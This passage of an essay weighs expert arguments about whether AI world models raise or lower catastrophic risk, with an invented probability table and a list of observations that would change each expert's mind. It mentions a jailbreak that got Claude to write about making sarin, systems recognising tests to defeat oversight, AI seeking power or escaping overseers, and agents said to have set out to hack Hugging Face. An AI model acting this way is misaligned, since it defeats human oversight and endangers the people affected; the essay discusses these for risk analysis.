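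According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that world models will form inside networks given enough video, simulation and other data, whereas LeCun thinks a new architecture is necessary. If he succeeds in building it, he can no longer cite AI's lack of a world model as a reason for calm.

Gary Marcus is often grouped with LeCun because he considers generative AI too flawed to be transformative, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). But Marcus uses those flaws as an argument for caution, and at a 2023 Senate hearing he and OpenAI's Sam Altman both urged politicians to consider regulation.

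### Poor world models and unsafe products

Marcus sets out this argument in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025). One of his examples is a chatbot that correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, and then tried to make that move in a game. Another said that the American comedian Harry Shearer was British, although his Wikipedia page gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. Marcus argues:

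1. Language models lack stable models of the things they deal with, which they could update as those things change.
2. Without such models they make unpredictable errors and can't reliably follow their own rules.
3. People will use them anyway where errors can cost lives, including in war.
4. So deploying them is dangerous.

He differs from LeCun in his premise about deployment. If people notice the flaws in these systems' world models and keep the systems away from dams and weapons, the flaws limit the damage. If people install the systems anyway, the same flaws cause accidents, and the taxi network that failed after a single detour shows how suddenly this can happen.

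One of Marcus's examples doesn't fit his explanation well. Claude was instructed not to help anyone make chemical weapons, but a researcher got it to produce pages about making sarin gas. Marcus blames the lack of a world model that relates the rule to biology and to the conversation. But a person can fully understand a rule and still be talked into breaking it. A better model of chemistry would also make the sarin instructions more useful, so the improvement Marcus wants could increase the danger in this case.

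Astral Codex Ten replies to Marcus that people have world models only approximately, in that their messy patterns of thought resemble the tidy mathematical version when those patterns work well. People with patchy models of the world have built nuclear weapons, so this reply weakens the case for calm more than the case for caution.

### An invented calculation

We can see how the arguments interact by multiplying three probabilities:

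risk = P(dangerous capability) × P(misalignment, given capability) × P(oversight fails, given both)

The figures in the table are invented. They illustrate how the risk changes and are not estimates of it.

| Reading of the evidence | Capability | Misalignment | Oversight fails | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| World models are good, and nothing else changes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
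| They also make systems easier to align and oversee | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Instead, systems use them to recognise tests | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.126 |
| World models are poor, and danger requires good ones | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

When capability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the risk stays at 0.06 only if the product of the other two factors falls by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10. Lowering misalignment from 0.3 to 0.2 does this. Someone who accepts Pope's claim about values to this extent, but expects no improvement in oversight, should therefore keep the estimate at 0.06, because the fall to 0.042 comes from better oversight.

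A finding can raise one person's estimate of the risk and lower another's, depending on how likely each already thought dangerous capability was. Suppose Ann gives it a 0.4 chance and Ben a 0.9 chance, and they agree that a finding cuts the product of the other two factors, values and oversight, from 0.15 to 0.12. Ann raises her capability estimate to 0.6, so her risk rises from 0.06 to 0.072. Ben can raise his to at most 1, so his risk falls from 0.135 to 0.12. Ann therefore cites the finding as bad news and Ben cites it as good news, though they agree on what it shows about values and oversight. As capability becomes less doubtful, more people will be in Ben's position, and the argument will depend on the other two factors.

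The formula covers only misaligned systems, so it leaves out the misuse Bengio raises and the accidents Marcus raises. If poor world models reduced the risk in the table to 0.015 but raised the chance of a catastrophic accident from 0.01 to 0.06, the sum of the two would rise slightly, from 0.07 to 0.075.

### What the parties mean by a world model

Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. This is a state representation that must also be reliable, and he would like it to be as explicit as a database. He contrasts his definition with the one in a DeepMind paper, apparently that of Richens and colleagues, where the term means a transition model. He doubts that transition models will be enough for human-level AI.

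Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* says LeCun's world models represent both the structure and the dynamics of an environment, so they include a transition model. Hinton means something more like human understanding, which he judges by how well a chatbot grasps jokes. Barnett's argument doesn't depend on any of these, because his evidence is that GPT-4 gives sensible answers and does what people ask.

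Othello-GPT counts differently for Marcus, LeCun and Hinton. Marcus calls it the only solid result he has seen showing that a generative system maintains a full model of even modest complexity. It is only weak evidence for the transition model that LeCun wants. Hinton's joke test doesn't apply to it.

If everyone used the longer descriptions, some of the disagreement would disappear. Hinton and LeCun could both accept that chatbots explain jokes but in 2024 couldn't match a cat's understanding of the physical world. They would still disagree about whether a system without that understanding could take over.

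### Conclusions that survive either finding

Some people reach the same conclusion about catastrophic risk whether world models turn out to be strong or weak. Barnett accuses MIRI's researchers of something close to this. In his account, the machine in the old stories was dangerous because its goal left out things people care about, and now that language models seem to understand those things, the danger is that they won't care about them. The researchers reply that making an AI care was always the hard part, but Barnett quotes talks and papers in which they also treated specifying what people care about as hard.

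A pessimist can consistently see two obstacles, specifying values and making a system care about them, but solving the first should make them less pessimistic unless they were already nearly certain it would be solved. For example, if each problem had an independent 0.5 chance of being solved, the chance of solving both would be 0.25. Solving specification would raise this to 0.5.

LeCun has a similar problem on the optimistic side. He isn't worried about today's systems because they lack good world models, but he also isn't worried about the systems he wants to build, which would have them. For those he relies on a different premise, that designers can give them guardrails they must satisfy whenever they plan. Writing those guardrails means specifying values, which Barnett thinks language models have made easier.

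### What would change their minds

| Party | Observation that should weaken the view |
|---|---|
| Hinton | Much more capable systems that don't seek power when they could do so unnoticed |
| Barnett | Capable systems that often violate their users' obvious intentions, or that act against their own stated moral judgements |
| Belrose and Pope | A hidden goal that survives ordinary training, or a new training method that doesn't begin with human text |
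| Soares | An understanding of how a network's motives form, with predictions that hold when the network gains new options |
| LeCun | A design for a machine with a cat's memory, planning and grasp of the physical world |
| Marcus | A language model that keeps track of a chessboard or a set of people over long periods without mistakes |

Some of these observations can already be made. The agents that adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face in July 2026 are some evidence against Barnett's view, though weaker evidence if they mistook the site for part of an exercise.

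The disagreement between Soares and Pope is harder to settle with existing systems. Soares compares today's well-behaved models to squirrels that breed successfully. Nobody expects squirrels to invent birth control, so the fact that they haven't is no evidence of what much cleverer squirrels would do. If he is right, both sides predict roughly the good behaviour we see now, so it can't favour either. Watching a highly capable system that had a real chance to escape its overseers would be informative but, if Soares is right, catastrophic. A simulated chance would be safer, but Soares expects capable systems to tell the difference.
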